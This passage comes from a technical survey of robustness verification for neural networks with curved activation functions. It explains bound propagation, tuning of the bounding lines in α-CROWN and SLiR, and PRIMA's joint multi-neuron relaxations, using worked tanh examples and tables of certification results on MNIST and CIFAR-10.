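| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0258 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
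| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.00114 | 0.00055 | not tested | 0.00055 |

They left out sigmoid on CIFAR-10 because those networks were much less accurate than the others.

Curved activations added little to the running time. On a single processor core, one CIFAR-10 image took about 60 seconds with tanh, 58 with arctan and 49 with ReLU. This was strong evidence that one algorithm could handle all four functions in similar time.

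The evidence on tightness is weaker. The CIFAR-10 radius is about a seventh of one brightness step for tanh and less than a third of a step for ReLU. The tanh radii are about half the ReLU radii on both datasets, but they come from different trained networks, so some or all of the difference may be because the tanh networks are less robust, not because the tanh relaxation is looser. On small ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues could compare their bounds with the exact answer from Reluplex, a complete solver, but Reluplex does not handle tanh, sigmoid or arctan.

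### From chains of layers to any computation graph

CROWN's formulas assume that each layer feeds only the next, but many networks are not built this way. A residual network, for instance, adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, and an LSTM multiplies some of its internal values together. For several years, researchers derived and programmed the bounds separately for each new architecture.

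Xu and colleagues removed much of that work with auto_LiRPA, a library that applies linear bound propagation to any computation graph. Each node in the graph is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a tanh, and the edges carry results from one node to the next without forming loops. The library reads the graph from an ordinary PyTorch model, much as automatic differentiation does to compute gradients.

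Each type of operation needs a rule that turns coefficients on its output into coefficients on its inputs. Three kinds of rule cover most networks:

- Linear operations, including convolutions, pass the coefficients back exactly.
- Functions of one variable use a lower and an upper line, chosen by sign as before.
- Functions of two variables, such as products, use a lower and an upper plane.

The algorithm must also process the nodes in the right order. If several later nodes use a node's result, its coefficient is the sum of their contributions. The algorithm therefore counts how many of these later nodes remain unprocessed, and processes a node only when its count reaches zero. Choosing a line earlier could loosen the bound, because positive and negative contributions may partly cancel.

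Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small ReLU network that has two hidden layers of two neurons each. One neuron in the first layer influences the output through both neurons in the second. After the second layer is relaxed, its two contributions have coefficients −3.5 and 2. The backward pass adds them to get −1.5 and uses the neuron's upper line once. The library also has a forward mode, which moves from the input towards the output and bounds each node by linear functions of the input. It uses the upper line for the first contribution and the lower line for the second, although the neuron cannot be on both lines at once. The forward mode's lower bound on the output is −56, no better than interval arithmetic. The backward pass gives −42, and the true minimum is −33.

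Forward mode also scales badly with image size because it keeps one coefficient per input value for every neuron. On ImageNet, this is 150,528 coefficients per neuron, while the backward pass keeps 999, one per margin. Xu and colleagues suggest using forward mode for networks with few inputs and many outputs.

The algorithm is general, but its bounds are not always useful. Xu and colleagues tested two normally trained networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, and allowed an attacker to replace one word with a synonym. For a transformer with 82.0% accuracy, interval bounds certified 0.6% of the test reviews, forward mode 60.6%, and a combination of forward and backward modes 65.0%. For an LSTM with 84.9% accuracy, none of the three methods certified more than 0.6%.

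auto_LiRPA remains in wide use. According to LeCates and Wu, it computes the bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, apply it to graphs that contain a neural controller, the physical system it steers and a stability condition, all as one function to bound.

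New activation functions still need hand-written rules, unless the looser piece-by-piece bounds are good enough. For the one-variable activation functions that both methods support, Kern and colleagues counted 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with tunable linear bounds, and 154 in their own method.

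## Can the bounding lines be optimised for the property being proved?

The least-area rule makes a line tight on average over one neuron's interval, but the final bound depends only on the input where the combined linear function is lowest. A line that is looser on average can therefore give a better bound. Leading verifiers tune the slopes of the lines to raise the bound on the margin.

### A looser line can give a better bound

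In the worked example of the previous section, the margin is tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x) for x between −1 and 1. The lower line for the first neuron is the chord, with slope 0.6836, the only slope worth using there. The upper line for the second neuron can have any slope a between 0.420 and 0.816, the range of slopes on its upper envelope. Let b(a) be the smallest offset that keeps the line ax + b(a) above tanh. Subtracting this line from the chord gives

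margin ≥ (0.6836 − a)x + 0.2215 − b(a),

which has its minimum at one end of the region:

0.2215 − b(a) − |0.6836 − a|.

The last term is the cost of the x terms that fail to cancel. Four choices of slope give these results:

| Slope a | Offset b(a) | Area between line and tanh | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8162 | 0.0546 | 0.11 | 0.034 |
| 0.75 | 0.0880 | 0.18 | 0.067 |
| 0.6836 | 0.1274 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
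| 0.6 | 0.1852 | 0.37 | −0.047 |

The least-area line has slope 0.8162. Lowering the slope to the chord's more than doubles the area and nearly triples the bound. The new line is much looser at x = −1, where the margin is large anyway. At x = 1, where the margin is smallest, its gap to tanh falls from 0.109 to 0.049.

The best slope for the second neuron, 0.6836, depends on the slope of the first neuron's line, so no rule that uses only one neuron's interval could find it. In a network with thousands of neurons, the best slopes all depend on one another, so a verifier has to search for them.

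### The gradient search in α-CROWN

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced the search that most later work builds on, now known as α-CROWN. They developed it for ReLU. When a ReLU's interval straddles 0, the upper line is the chord, but the lower line can be z = αy for any α from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 0 or 1 by the least-area rule. α-CROWN starts from a quick choice of this kind and then improves it:

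1. Run linear bound propagation with the current values of α to get a lower bound on the margin.
2. Compute the gradient of that bound with respect to every α, by automatic differentiation.
3. Move each α a small step in the direction that raises the bound.
4. Reset any α that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, and repeat.

Every α in the range gives a valid line, so the bound is sound after every step and the verifier can stop at any time. The search may miss the best values, but that only makes the bound looser.

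If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best values of α give the same bound as a linear program that uses the full triangle for each ReLU. This follows because Salman and colleagues showed that the α values correspond to the dual variables of that program. Xu and colleagues report that the gradient search on a GPU can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program.

The search can also give a tighter bound than the linear program. A neuron's pre-activation interval depends on the lines in earlier layers, so changing those lines can tighten the intervals and therefore the relaxations of later neurons. A linear program has to keep the intervals fixed, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In one run that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN's bound starts well below the linear program's but soon overtakes it. Solving a new linear program with the tuned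 intervals then gives a bound only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

### Why curved functions are harder to tune

A ReLU's lower line passes through the origin, so changing its slope within the allowed range never makes it invalid. With a curved function, every new slope needs a new offset. In the example, changing the slope from 0.8162 to 0.6836 while keeping the offset at 0.0546 would put the upper line 0.073 below tanh at x ≈ 0.64, making the bound unsound.

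Repeating the soundness procedures of LinSyn or SOL for every neuron at every step of a gradient search would take too long. The search needs a formula, or at least a very fast routine, that maps any slope to a sound offset.

One solution is to derive such a formula by hand for each function. The α-CROWN software has hand-made tunable lines for sigmoid and tanh, and Shi and colleagues added them for GELU and sine. They also measured how much tuning helps, by testing 100 MNIST images on each of eight networks:

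| Network (layers × neurons) | Radius | Fixed lines | Tuned lines | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 53 | 62 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 63 | 81 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 49 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 65 | 84 | 97 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 65 | 94 |
| tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 24 | 72 | 97 |
| tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 44 | 58 | 96 |
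| tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 55 | 69 | 98 |

Across all eight networks, tuning raised the number of certified images from 371 to 553, out of 766 for which the attack found no counterexample. Part of this gain may come from repairing poor starting lines. On the first two tanh networks, DeepPoly certified 38 and 39 images with its simple parallel lines, more than the CROWN software did with its fixed lines. Kern and colleagues also show an interval on which α-CROWN's starting lines for tanh enclose an area of 7.48, while their own lines enclose 4.54.

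Shi and colleagues tested tuned lines on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. For each network, they kept 100 images that fixed lines could not certify at a radius of 1/255 and for which an attack found no counterexample. For four-layer GELU networks, tuned lines certified 44 of these images with 100 neurons per layer, 33 with 200 and 27 with 500. For sine networks of the same sizes, tuned lines never certified more than 4.

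### A formula for sigmoid

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derived an exact formula for sigmoid's offset. A tight line with slope α usually touches the curve at a point where sigmoid itself has slope α. There are two such points,

y = ±arcosh(1/(2α) − 1),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The positive point lies on the concave side and gives the upper line, and the negative point gives the lower line. In both cases the offset is sigmoid(y) − αy. For α = 0.2, the points are ±0.962, the upper line is 0.2y + 0.531 and the lower line is 0.2y + 0.469.

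The formula gives a valid upper line only if the left end of the graph also lies below it. The line 0.2y + 0.531 is valid on [−2, 2] but not on [−3, 3], where it passes below the curve at the left end. The method, called α-sig, therefore computes the range of slopes on each neuron's envelopes before the search begins and restricts the search to that range.

The search then works as in α-CROWN, except that α-sig recomputes the sign of each neuron's coefficient at every step. This sign determines whether the bound uses the neuron's upper or lower line, and it can change as the slopes in later layers change.

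Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons. Each method ran for 300 steps to find a lower bound on the sum of the outputs, with every input between −1 and 1. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig's bound was tighter on all 20 networks, but only by 0.03% to 1.06%. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, its bound ranged from 33% looser to 28% tighter.

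α-sig was also 8 times faster on the largest networks and 360 times faster on the smallest. But α-CROWN took about 37 seconds even with five neurons per layer, so much of its time on small networks was probably fixed overhead. The two methods also did different amounts of work. α-sig took its pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic and never tightened them, and Chevalier and colleagues think α-CROWN's better intervals explain its advantage on the small networks.

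The word "tightest" in the paper's title applies to one neuron with a given interval. The tangents of α-sig together define the exact convex hull of sigmoid on that interval, so no other lines could tighten it. But the final bound also depends on the intervals. The experiment doesn't show how many more images α-sig would certify on a trained classifier.

### Tuning two numbers for the whole network

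König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, used a gradient-free search to tune only two numbers, a starting point and a multiplier, which all neurons share. To find a neuron's upper line, their method starts with the tangent at the starting point. If necessary, it repeatedly multiplies the point by the multiplier, moving outwards until the tangent is a valid bound. Neurons end up with different tangent points because their intervals differ.

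SMAC, a general tool for tuning algorithm settings, selects values of the two numbers to try. It fits a statistical model to the bounds obtained so far and uses it to select the next values. The search runs separately for each image, with 150 trials each time.

The tests covered sigmoid and tanh networks in 16 combinations of network and radius, with 100 images in each. The average lower bound improved by 25%, but almost half of that improvement comes from a single combination, a convolutional sigmoid network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. There the average bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5, and the number of certified images rose from 0 to 1. At a radius of 2/255 on the same network, the average bound improved by only 1%, but two more images became certifiable because their bounds had been just below zero. Over all 16 combinations, the number of certified images rose from 252 to 260.

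The average bound is therefore a poor guide to how many images a method can certify. The sigmoid results suggest that gradient search leaves some room for improvement. The baseline for those networks already used α-CROWN's tuning, and the two-number search still found a better average bound in 10 of 12 combinations. The tanh results are weaker evidence because the version of CROWN in the comparison did not tune tanh lines.

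### SLiR: sound offsets for any function

SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations), which Kern and colleagues published in June 2026, extends gradient search to almost any activation function f. It shifts a line of any slope m far enough to make it a valid bound. For an upper line, the offset is the largest value of f(y) − my on the interval.

For tanh, SLiR only has to compare the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve has slope m. With m = 0.6836 on [−1, 1], those points are ±0.636, and the four values are

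- −0.078 at y = −1
- −0.127 at y = −0.636
- 0.127 at y = 0.636
- 0.078 at y = 1.

The largest is 0.127, the offset that gave the best bound in the example. Sigmoid and ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, also have formulas for these points.

For GELU, SiLU and Mish, which have no such formula, SLiR builds its piecewise linear enclosure before the search starts. It first joins points on the graph with straight segments, making each as long as it can while keeping the error near 0.0001. It then computes how far to shift each segment up or down so that the curve cannot cross it.

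The second stage has to be rigorous. SLiR uses Piyavskii's algorithm, which needs only a Lipschitz constant L for the function g that it minimises. If the algorithm has sampled g at two points p and q, then between them

g(y) ≥ g(p) − L(y − p) and g(y) ≥ g(q) − L(q − y).

The two lines form a V, and g cannot fall below the bottom of the V. The algorithm samples g at the bottom of the deepest V, replacing that V with two shallower ones. It repeats this until the bottom of the deepest V is within 0.0001 of g or it has taken 1,000 steps. The bound is sound either way.

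On each straight piece, f(y) − my is largest at one end, so SLiR only has to compare the values at the ends of the pieces to find an offset. The number of rigorous optimisations depends on the number of pieces, not on the number of neurons or search steps.

### Keeping the search stable

When Kern and colleagues let the search choose any slope, the bounds became much worse after the first step, even though the offsets kept the lines sound. Most slopes give needlessly loose lines, and the useful range can be narrow. In one of their examples it runs from 0.057 to 0.125, so a step of 0.05 crosses most of it.

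SLiR therefore restricts each slope to the range found on the relevant envelope. As explained earlier, this excludes no line worth using. SLiR estimates the range from points on the graph and recomputes it at every step, because the neuron's interval may have shrunk. It then writes the slope as

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min) · sigmoid(θ)

and searches over θ. Any value of θ gives a slope inside the range, and neurons with narrow ranges automatically take smaller steps.

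Limiting the range of slopes and searching over θ matter more than the refinements to the enclosure. On six MNIST networks, the full method certified 360 images in total. The total fell to 340 with a wider range of slopes, to 346 when searching over the slope directly instead of θ, and to 356 with the standard version of Piyavskii's algorithm instead of the improved one.

### How many more images does SLiR certify?

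Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional networks that Paulsen and Wang had trained with six activation functions. These were GELU, Mish, Swish (SiLU), AtanSq (arctan(y)² − y), LiSHT (y·tanh(y)) and LogLog (1 − e^(−e^y)). The MNIST networks have three hidden layers with 2,608 neurons in total, and the CIFAR-10 networks have four with 5,376. They used 100 images per network, with a radius of 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Both SLiR and α-CROWN took 20 tuning steps for each lower and each upper output bound.

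In the table, "best untuned rival" means the highest count among LinSyn, SOL and example-guided synthesis, which do not tune their bounding lines for the property being proved.

| Network | Attack upper bound | Best untuned rival | α-CROWN, tuned | SLiR before tuning | SLiR, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AtanSq | 88 | 16 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| MNIST, GELU | 92 | 73 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 95 | 11 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
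| MNIST, LogLog | 85 | 24 | failed | 23 | 32 |
| MNIST, Mish | 92 | 28 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| MNIST, Swish | 86 | 76 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10, AtanSq | 59 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 60 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, LogLog | 39 | 27 | failed | 26 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 60 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 61 | 24 | 5 | 23 | 23 |

SLiR certified more images than α-CROWN on every network except the CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, where both certified none. For GELU, which has hand-designed tunable lines in α-CROWN, SLiR certified 75 images on MNIST and 21 on CIFAR-10, compared with 70 and 14 for α-CROWN. SLiR's advantage was larger for Mish and Swish because α-CROWN bounds them piece by piece.

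Most of this advantage comes from better starting lines. Before tuning, SLiR certified 72 GELU images on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, and tuning added 3 and 1. For Swish, tuning added none on either dataset, and SOL's fixed lines certified one more CIFAR-10 image than SLiR's tuned ones. Tuning added more on MNIST for AtanSq (7 images) and LogLog (9). Kern and colleagues suggest that neurons in the MNIST networks have wider intervals, which would leave more slopes to choose from.

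According to its abstract, SLiR verifies "up to 7.8×" more properties than the state of the art. That figure is for LiSHT on MNIST, where SLiR certified 86 images and example-guided synthesis certified 11. Only five of the 86 needed tuning. LiSHT is also rarely used, and the rival methods handle it badly, so the ratio is weak evidence of how SLiR compares on GELU or SiLU.

SLiR and α-CROWN perform about equally on activation functions that α-CROWN handles well. On fully connected MNIST networks with 6 layers of 500 neurons, again at a radius of 8/255, each certified 33 of 100 images with sigmoid. With tanh, SLiR certified 21 and α-CROWN 20. SLiR also certified 64 images on an ELU network, which α-CROWN could not process.

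The evidence is mixed on whether tuning can make up for a poor initial GELU relaxation. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, which has the same first author as the SLiR paper, describes another hand-made GELU relaxation. It was much tighter than the one by Shi and colleagues before tuning, but the difference almost disappeared afterwards. In the SLiR tests, α-CROWN's GELU lines performed worse than SLiR's both before and after tuning.

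### What tuning costs

Tuning repeats the whole bound computation, including the pre-activation bounds, at every step. On four processor cores, the total times for the GELU networks were:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN before tuning | 6.7 s | 13.6 s |
| α-CROWN, tuned | 3,488 s | 19,465 s |
| SLiR before tuning | 647 s | 466 s |
| SLiR, tuned | 5,794 s | 17,880 s |

Tuning made α-CROWN about 500 times slower on MNIST, where it certified six more images, and 1,400 times slower on CIFAR-10, where it certified three more. SLiR's starting lines take much longer to compute than α-CROWN's, because SLiR builds the enclosures and runs 100 steps of gradient descent to find lines with a small area. When both methods tune their lines, their times are similar, except for Mish on CIFAR-10. There, α-CROWN took 76,707 seconds and SLiR took 18,806, because α-CROWN splits Mish into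 simpler operations, which makes the network effectively deeper.

For GELU on CIFAR-10, SLiR certified 20 images in under 8 minutes before tuning. Tuning took almost 5 hours and certified one more image. These times would be shorter on a graphics processor, for which α-CROWN was designed.

### The remaining gap

After tuning, SLiR left 17 GELU images on MNIST and 39 on CIFAR-10 neither certified nor refuted. There are three possible reasons for each of these images:

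- The image is not robust, and the attack failed to find a counterexample.
- Lines that would certify it exist, but the search did not find them.
- No choice of lines for the separate neurons is tight enough.

The counts alone cannot separate these cases.

Other results show that weak attacks don't explain every undecided image. On Shi and colleagues' smallest CIFAR-10 GELU network, tuned lines certified 44 of the 100 hard images, and splitting neurons' intervals raised this to 82. At least 38 of the 56 images that tuning left undecided were therefore robust. This result doesn't show whether a better search for lines could have certified them without splitting.

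The tanh example is small enough to work out why its bound is loose. The best tuned bound is 0.094, the same as with the full convex hull of each neuron, so no choice of lines can improve it. The true minimum is 0.144, and the gap of 0.05 comes from relaxing the two neurons separately although both depend on the same x.

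## What is gained by relaxing several inputs or neurons together?

In the tanh example, the separate convex hulls reach their minimum margin of 0.094 at x ≈ 0.64, where they allow the first neuron to output 0.656 and the second 0.562. No single input to the real network produces both values, because the first neuron outputs 0.656 only at x ≈ 0.29 and the second outputs 0.562 only at x ≈ 0.64.

The loss is visible in a plot of the first neuron's output z₁ against the second neuron's output z₂. As x runs from −1 to 1, the true pairs trace a curve from (−0.46, −0.76) to (0.91, 0.76). At each x, the separate hulls allow one interval for z₁ and another for z₂, which together form a rectangle of allowed pairs around the true one. The relaxed minimum of z₁ − z₂ is at the corner of one such rectangle, where z₁ is lowest and z₂ is highest.

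A constraint that links the two outputs can cut off that corner. The inequality z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0.143 holds for every x in the region, and no combination of constraints on the separate neurons implies it. The convex hull of the whole curve would give the exact minimum, but computing it for a real network is as hard as the original problem. Practical methods therefore take joint hulls of small parts of the network. Some relax one activation together with all the inputs to its weighted sum, and others relax a few neurons in the same layer together.

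### One activation and all its inputs

Consider a ReLU neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1 and output z = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, so the usual triangle gives the upper bound

z ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but this bound allows 0.5. The weighted sum is 0 at this point. It also averages 0 over the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose outputs average 0.5. Because the triangle depends only on the weighted sum, it allows the same outputs in both cases.

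The convex hull over both inputs is exact at (1, 0), because that point is a corner of the input square and so is not a convex combination of other points. The hull's upper bounds are z ≤ x₁ and z ≤ x₂, while the triangle's upper bound is their average, z ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. The volume between the upper bound and the true function is 1/3 for the triangle and 1/6 for the hull.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues applied this idea to ReLU verification in 2020. Suppose there are n inputs between 0 and 1 with positive weights wᵢ. (Flipping and rescaling the inputs turns any box into this case.) For a subset I of the inputs, let r(I) be the neuron's weighted sum when the inputs in I are 0 and all others are 1. If r(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when one more input h is also set to 0, then

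z ≤ (the sum of wᵢxᵢ over i in I) + r(I)·xₕ.

In the example, I = {1} and h = 2 give r(I) = 0 and the bound z ≤ x₁. The number of subsets can grow exponentially with n, so a verifier solves a relaxation with only a few of the inequalities, then looks for one that the solution violates and adds it.

In tests by Müller and colleagues, relaxing several neurons together certified 429 of 1,000 MNIST images on a normally trained ReLU network with five layers of 100 neurons. DeepPoly, which relaxes each neuron separately, certified about 160. The joint relaxation took 137 seconds per image.

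### Extending the formula to tanh and sigmoid

Carrasco and Muñoz derived the corresponding convex hull for any activation that is convex or S-shaped. As before, they rescale the inputs so that each lies between 0 and 1 and has a positive weight. The weighted sum then ranges from b to b + w₁ + … + wₙ. Let d be the upper tangent point on that interval, as in the one-dimensional envelope.

To find the upper envelope at an input x, draw a ray from the origin through x. There are three cases:

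- If the weighted sum at x is at least d, the envelope is the activation itself.
- If the sum is below d at x but reaches d before the ray leaves the box, the envelope is the straight part of the one-dimensional envelope.
- If the ray leaves the box before the sum reaches d, the envelope is a straight line along the ray, from the function's value at the origin to the envelope's value at the exit point.

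In the last case, the exit point lies on a face of the box where the largest coordinate, xᵢ, has become 1. The envelope on that face is the same problem with one input fewer. If E is the face's envelope at the exit point, then

envelope at x = σ(b) + xᵢ(E − σ(b)).

The calculation is therefore recursive and needs at most n one-dimensional envelopes for each x. The lower envelope of an S-shaped function follows by reflection.

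Carrasco and Muñoz illustrate the formula with sigmoid(10x₁ + 5x₂ − 10). The sum runs from −10 to 5, and the tangent point is about 2.44. At x = (0.8, 0.2), the sum is −1 and the true output is 0.269. The ray from the origin through x leaves the box at (1, 0.25), where the sum is 1.25, which is below the tangent point. On the face x₁ = 1, the sum runs from 0 to 5, where sigmoid is concave, so the envelope there equals sigmoid and E = 0.777. The joint envelope at x is therefore about 0.8 × 0.777 = 0.622, compared with 0.666 for the one-dimensional envelope.

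The improvement is much larger at the corners, where the joint envelope is exact. At (0, 1) the true output is 0.007, while the one-dimensional envelope allows 0.37. Averaged over the square, the joint envelope closes 14% of the gap between the one-dimensional envelope and the function, and in an example with three inputs it closes 30%.

Carrasco and Muñoz list SiLU as S-shaped after a reflection. But SiLU has two inflection points, so their formula applies only if the weighted sum's interval contains at most one of them. The same condition applies to GELU.

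### Finding the cuts, and what they gained

The envelope is curved, so a linear program can use only some of its tangent planes. Carrasco and Muñoz add them where the solver needs them:

1. Solve a simple linear relaxation for the lower or upper bound of one neuron.
2. At the solution, check whether any earlier neuron's output lies outside its joint envelopes.
3. For each such neuron, add the tangent plane that separates the solution from the hull.
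4. Solve again, for at most 20 rounds or until the bound changes by no more than 0.00001.

In the two-input ReLU example, the first solution might be x = (1, 0) with z = 0.5. The cut z ≤ x₂ removes it.

The method was tested on six MNIST networks with five or six hidden layers, most of them only five neurons wide. Two networks used sigmoid, two ELU and two SELU, a scaled version of ELU. The tests measured how much the cuts tightened each neuron's bounds relative to the starting relaxation, and compared joint envelopes with one-dimensional ones. With SELU, joint envelopes added 13 to 23 percentage points to the improvement in most cases in layers 5 and 6. With ELU, they added 10 to 24 points in layer 5 and 5 to 6 in layer 6. With sigmoid, they never added more than about 2.8 points.

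Carrasco and Muñoz think the improvement for sigmoid was so small because sigmoid maps its input to a narrow range. A tighter bound on its input hardly changes the bound on its output, so the improvement fades through the layers instead of building up. Tanh would have the same drawback, though they did not test it.

The experiment also did not certify any images. Its input region contained every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1. Certification considers a region around a single image, where pre-activation intervals are much narrower, so the gains could be quite different.

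### Linking several neurons of a layer

The other approach is to relax the outputs of several neurons together. Singh and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as k-ReLU, which computes the convex hull of the inputs and outputs of k ReLU neurons together.

Müller and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs whose inputs satisfy |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2 and y₂ ≤ 1.2. If y₁ = 2, then y₂ must be 0 and the outputs are 2 and 0. But the second neuron's triangle, built for the interval from −2 to 1.2, still allows an output of 0.75 at y₂ = 0. Separate triangles therefore let the outputs add up to 2.75. The joint hull includes the constraint

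z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + (y₁ + y₂)/2,

which limits the total to 2, the true maximum.

k-ReLU computes each hull exactly, in a space with 2k dimensions. For four ReLUs this takes several minutes per group. For tanh or sigmoid, even three neurons can take minutes, because each added output doubles the number of corners. PRIMA, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, makes such groups affordable by computing a slightly larger set than the hull. It works in four steps.

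PRIMA divides the neurons of a layer into sets and selects small overlapping groups within each set. Its experiments used groups of three and, for tanh and sigmoid, sets of 10. A set of 10 neurons contains 120 groups of three, but at most 13 can be selected if no two groups may share more than one neuron.

**Octahedral projection.** The inputs to a group of k neurons lie in a complicated region that depends on all earlier layers. PRIMA replaces it with a simpler region, defined by bounds on sums and differences of the inputs, such as y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₃. Each input has coefficient −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 constraints, or 26 for three neurons. Each sum is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so ordinary linear bound propagation can bound it.

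PRIMA's split-bound-lift method cuts each neuron's interval in two, which divides the region for three neurons into eight pieces. In each piece, it bounds every activation with a lower and an upper line. For ReLU, a cut at 0 makes these lines exact. For tanh and sigmoid, PRIMA uses DeepPoly's simple lines and chooses the cut that minimizes the area between them. It then merges the pieces into one convex set, adding one output variable at a time so that the early merges use fewer dimensions.

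Each merge requires the convex hull of two polytopes, which are sets bounded by flat faces. A polytope can be described by its corners or by its faces. Merging is easy with corners, but a linear program needs faces, and converting between the two can take exponential time. PRIMA's partial double description method works in the dual, where faces become corners and a convex hull becomes an intersection. It looks for corners of the intersection by following straight lines from one polytope's corners that lie inside the other polytope to those that lie outside it, and recording where each line first crosses a face.

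This search can miss some corners. A missing corner in the dual corresponds to a missing face in the original, so the resulting set is larger than necessary but still sound. PRIMA runs the search in both directions and combines the corners it finds. The result is exact in up to three dimensions.

With these steps, approximating the hull for a group of three tanh or sigmoid neurons takes about 10 milliseconds. For groups of three ReLUs, the approximation's volume is only a few percent larger than the exact hull's, and about a third of the volume obtained by relaxing each ReLU separately with a triangle.

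### PRIMA on the tanh example

The octahedral constraints for the tanh example include y₁ − y₂ = 0.5, so the relaxation captures the two neurons' shared dependence on x. The best cuts, at 0.5 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, both correspond to x = 0, so they leave two pieces.

For x from −1 to 0, the lines give a margin of at least 0.324 + 0.025x, which never falls below 0.299. For x from 0 to 1, they give

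- z₁ ≥ 0.443x + 0.462
- z₂ ≤ 0.420x + 0.342.

The margin there is at least 0.120 + 0.023x, so its lowest value is 0.120. Every point in the merged set is a mixture of points from the two pieces, so the joint constraint is z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0.120. This is tighter than 0.094, the best possible bound when the neurons are relaxed separately. DeepPoly's lines without the cuts would give only −0.86.

The remaining gap to the true minimum of 0.144 comes from the lines within each piece, and more pieces or better lines would shrink it. In deeper networks, even exact joint hulls of whole layers do not always give the true minimum, as a later section explains.

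### Results on tanh and sigmoid networks

Müller and colleagues tested PRIMA on 100 MNIST images for each of eight normally trained networks, at radii where DeepPoly certified fewer than half of the images:

| Network (layers × neurons) | Radius | DeepPoly | PRIMA | PRIMA, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 38 | 61 | 73 |
| tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 39 | 68 | 170 |
| tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 52 | 183 |
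| tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 30 | 28 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 97 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 43 | 73 | 267 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 38 | 56 | 336 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 51 | 50 |

PRIMA certified between 14 and 34 more images per network. DeepPoly took at most one second per image.

The joint constraints do not account for all of this gain, because on the fully connected networks PRIMA also tightened individual neurons' intervals by solving extra optimisation problems, which DeepPoly does not do. PRIMA skipped that step on the two convolutional networks, so they show the effect of the joint constraints more clearly. There, PRIMA still certified 14 more images than DeepPoly with tanh and 21 more with sigmoid.

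Shi and colleagues tested a single-neuron method with tuned lines on networks of the same sizes, at the same radii, and it certified more images than PRIMA on all eight. The total was 553, compared with 444 for PRIMA and 252 for DeepPoly. This is probably because PRIMA builds its joint constraints from DeepPoly's loose lines and never tunes them for the property. The comparison shows that better lines for separate neurons can certify more images than joint constraints built from loose ones, but it doesn't show that linking neurons is useless.

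The benefit of joint constraints is clearer on ReLU networks because the lines within each piece are exact. On the five-layer network mentioned earlier, PRIMA certified 510 of 1,000 images, compared with 441 for k-ReLU and 429 for the joint relaxation over a neuron's inputs. An attack found no counterexample for 842 of the images.

The largest network in the PRIMA tests has 107,032 neurons, uses both ReLU and tanh, and predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. At a radius of 2/255, PRIMA narrowed the average certified range of steering angles from 19.6 to 16.5 degrees. At 1/255, it reduced the certified error only from 10.35 to 10.17 degrees and took about 130 seconds per image.

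Müller and colleagues say PRIMA can handle any bounded activation, but they tested it only on networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. They also explain how to treat max pooling, which takes the largest of several values, but none of those networks uses it. GELU would fit the framework if someone supplied cuts and lines for it. Cutting GELU at each of its two inflection points could give a group of three neurons 27 pieces instead of eight.

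### Where the cost arises

The number of possible groups grows much faster than the layer. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three, and a layer of 1,000 has about 166 million. At 10 milliseconds per group, computing all of them would take 27 minutes for the smaller layer and 19 days for the larger. A verifier can process only a tiny fraction of the groups, so it may miss the ones that matter for the property. PRIMA processed about 400 groups for one image on the five-layer ReLU network.

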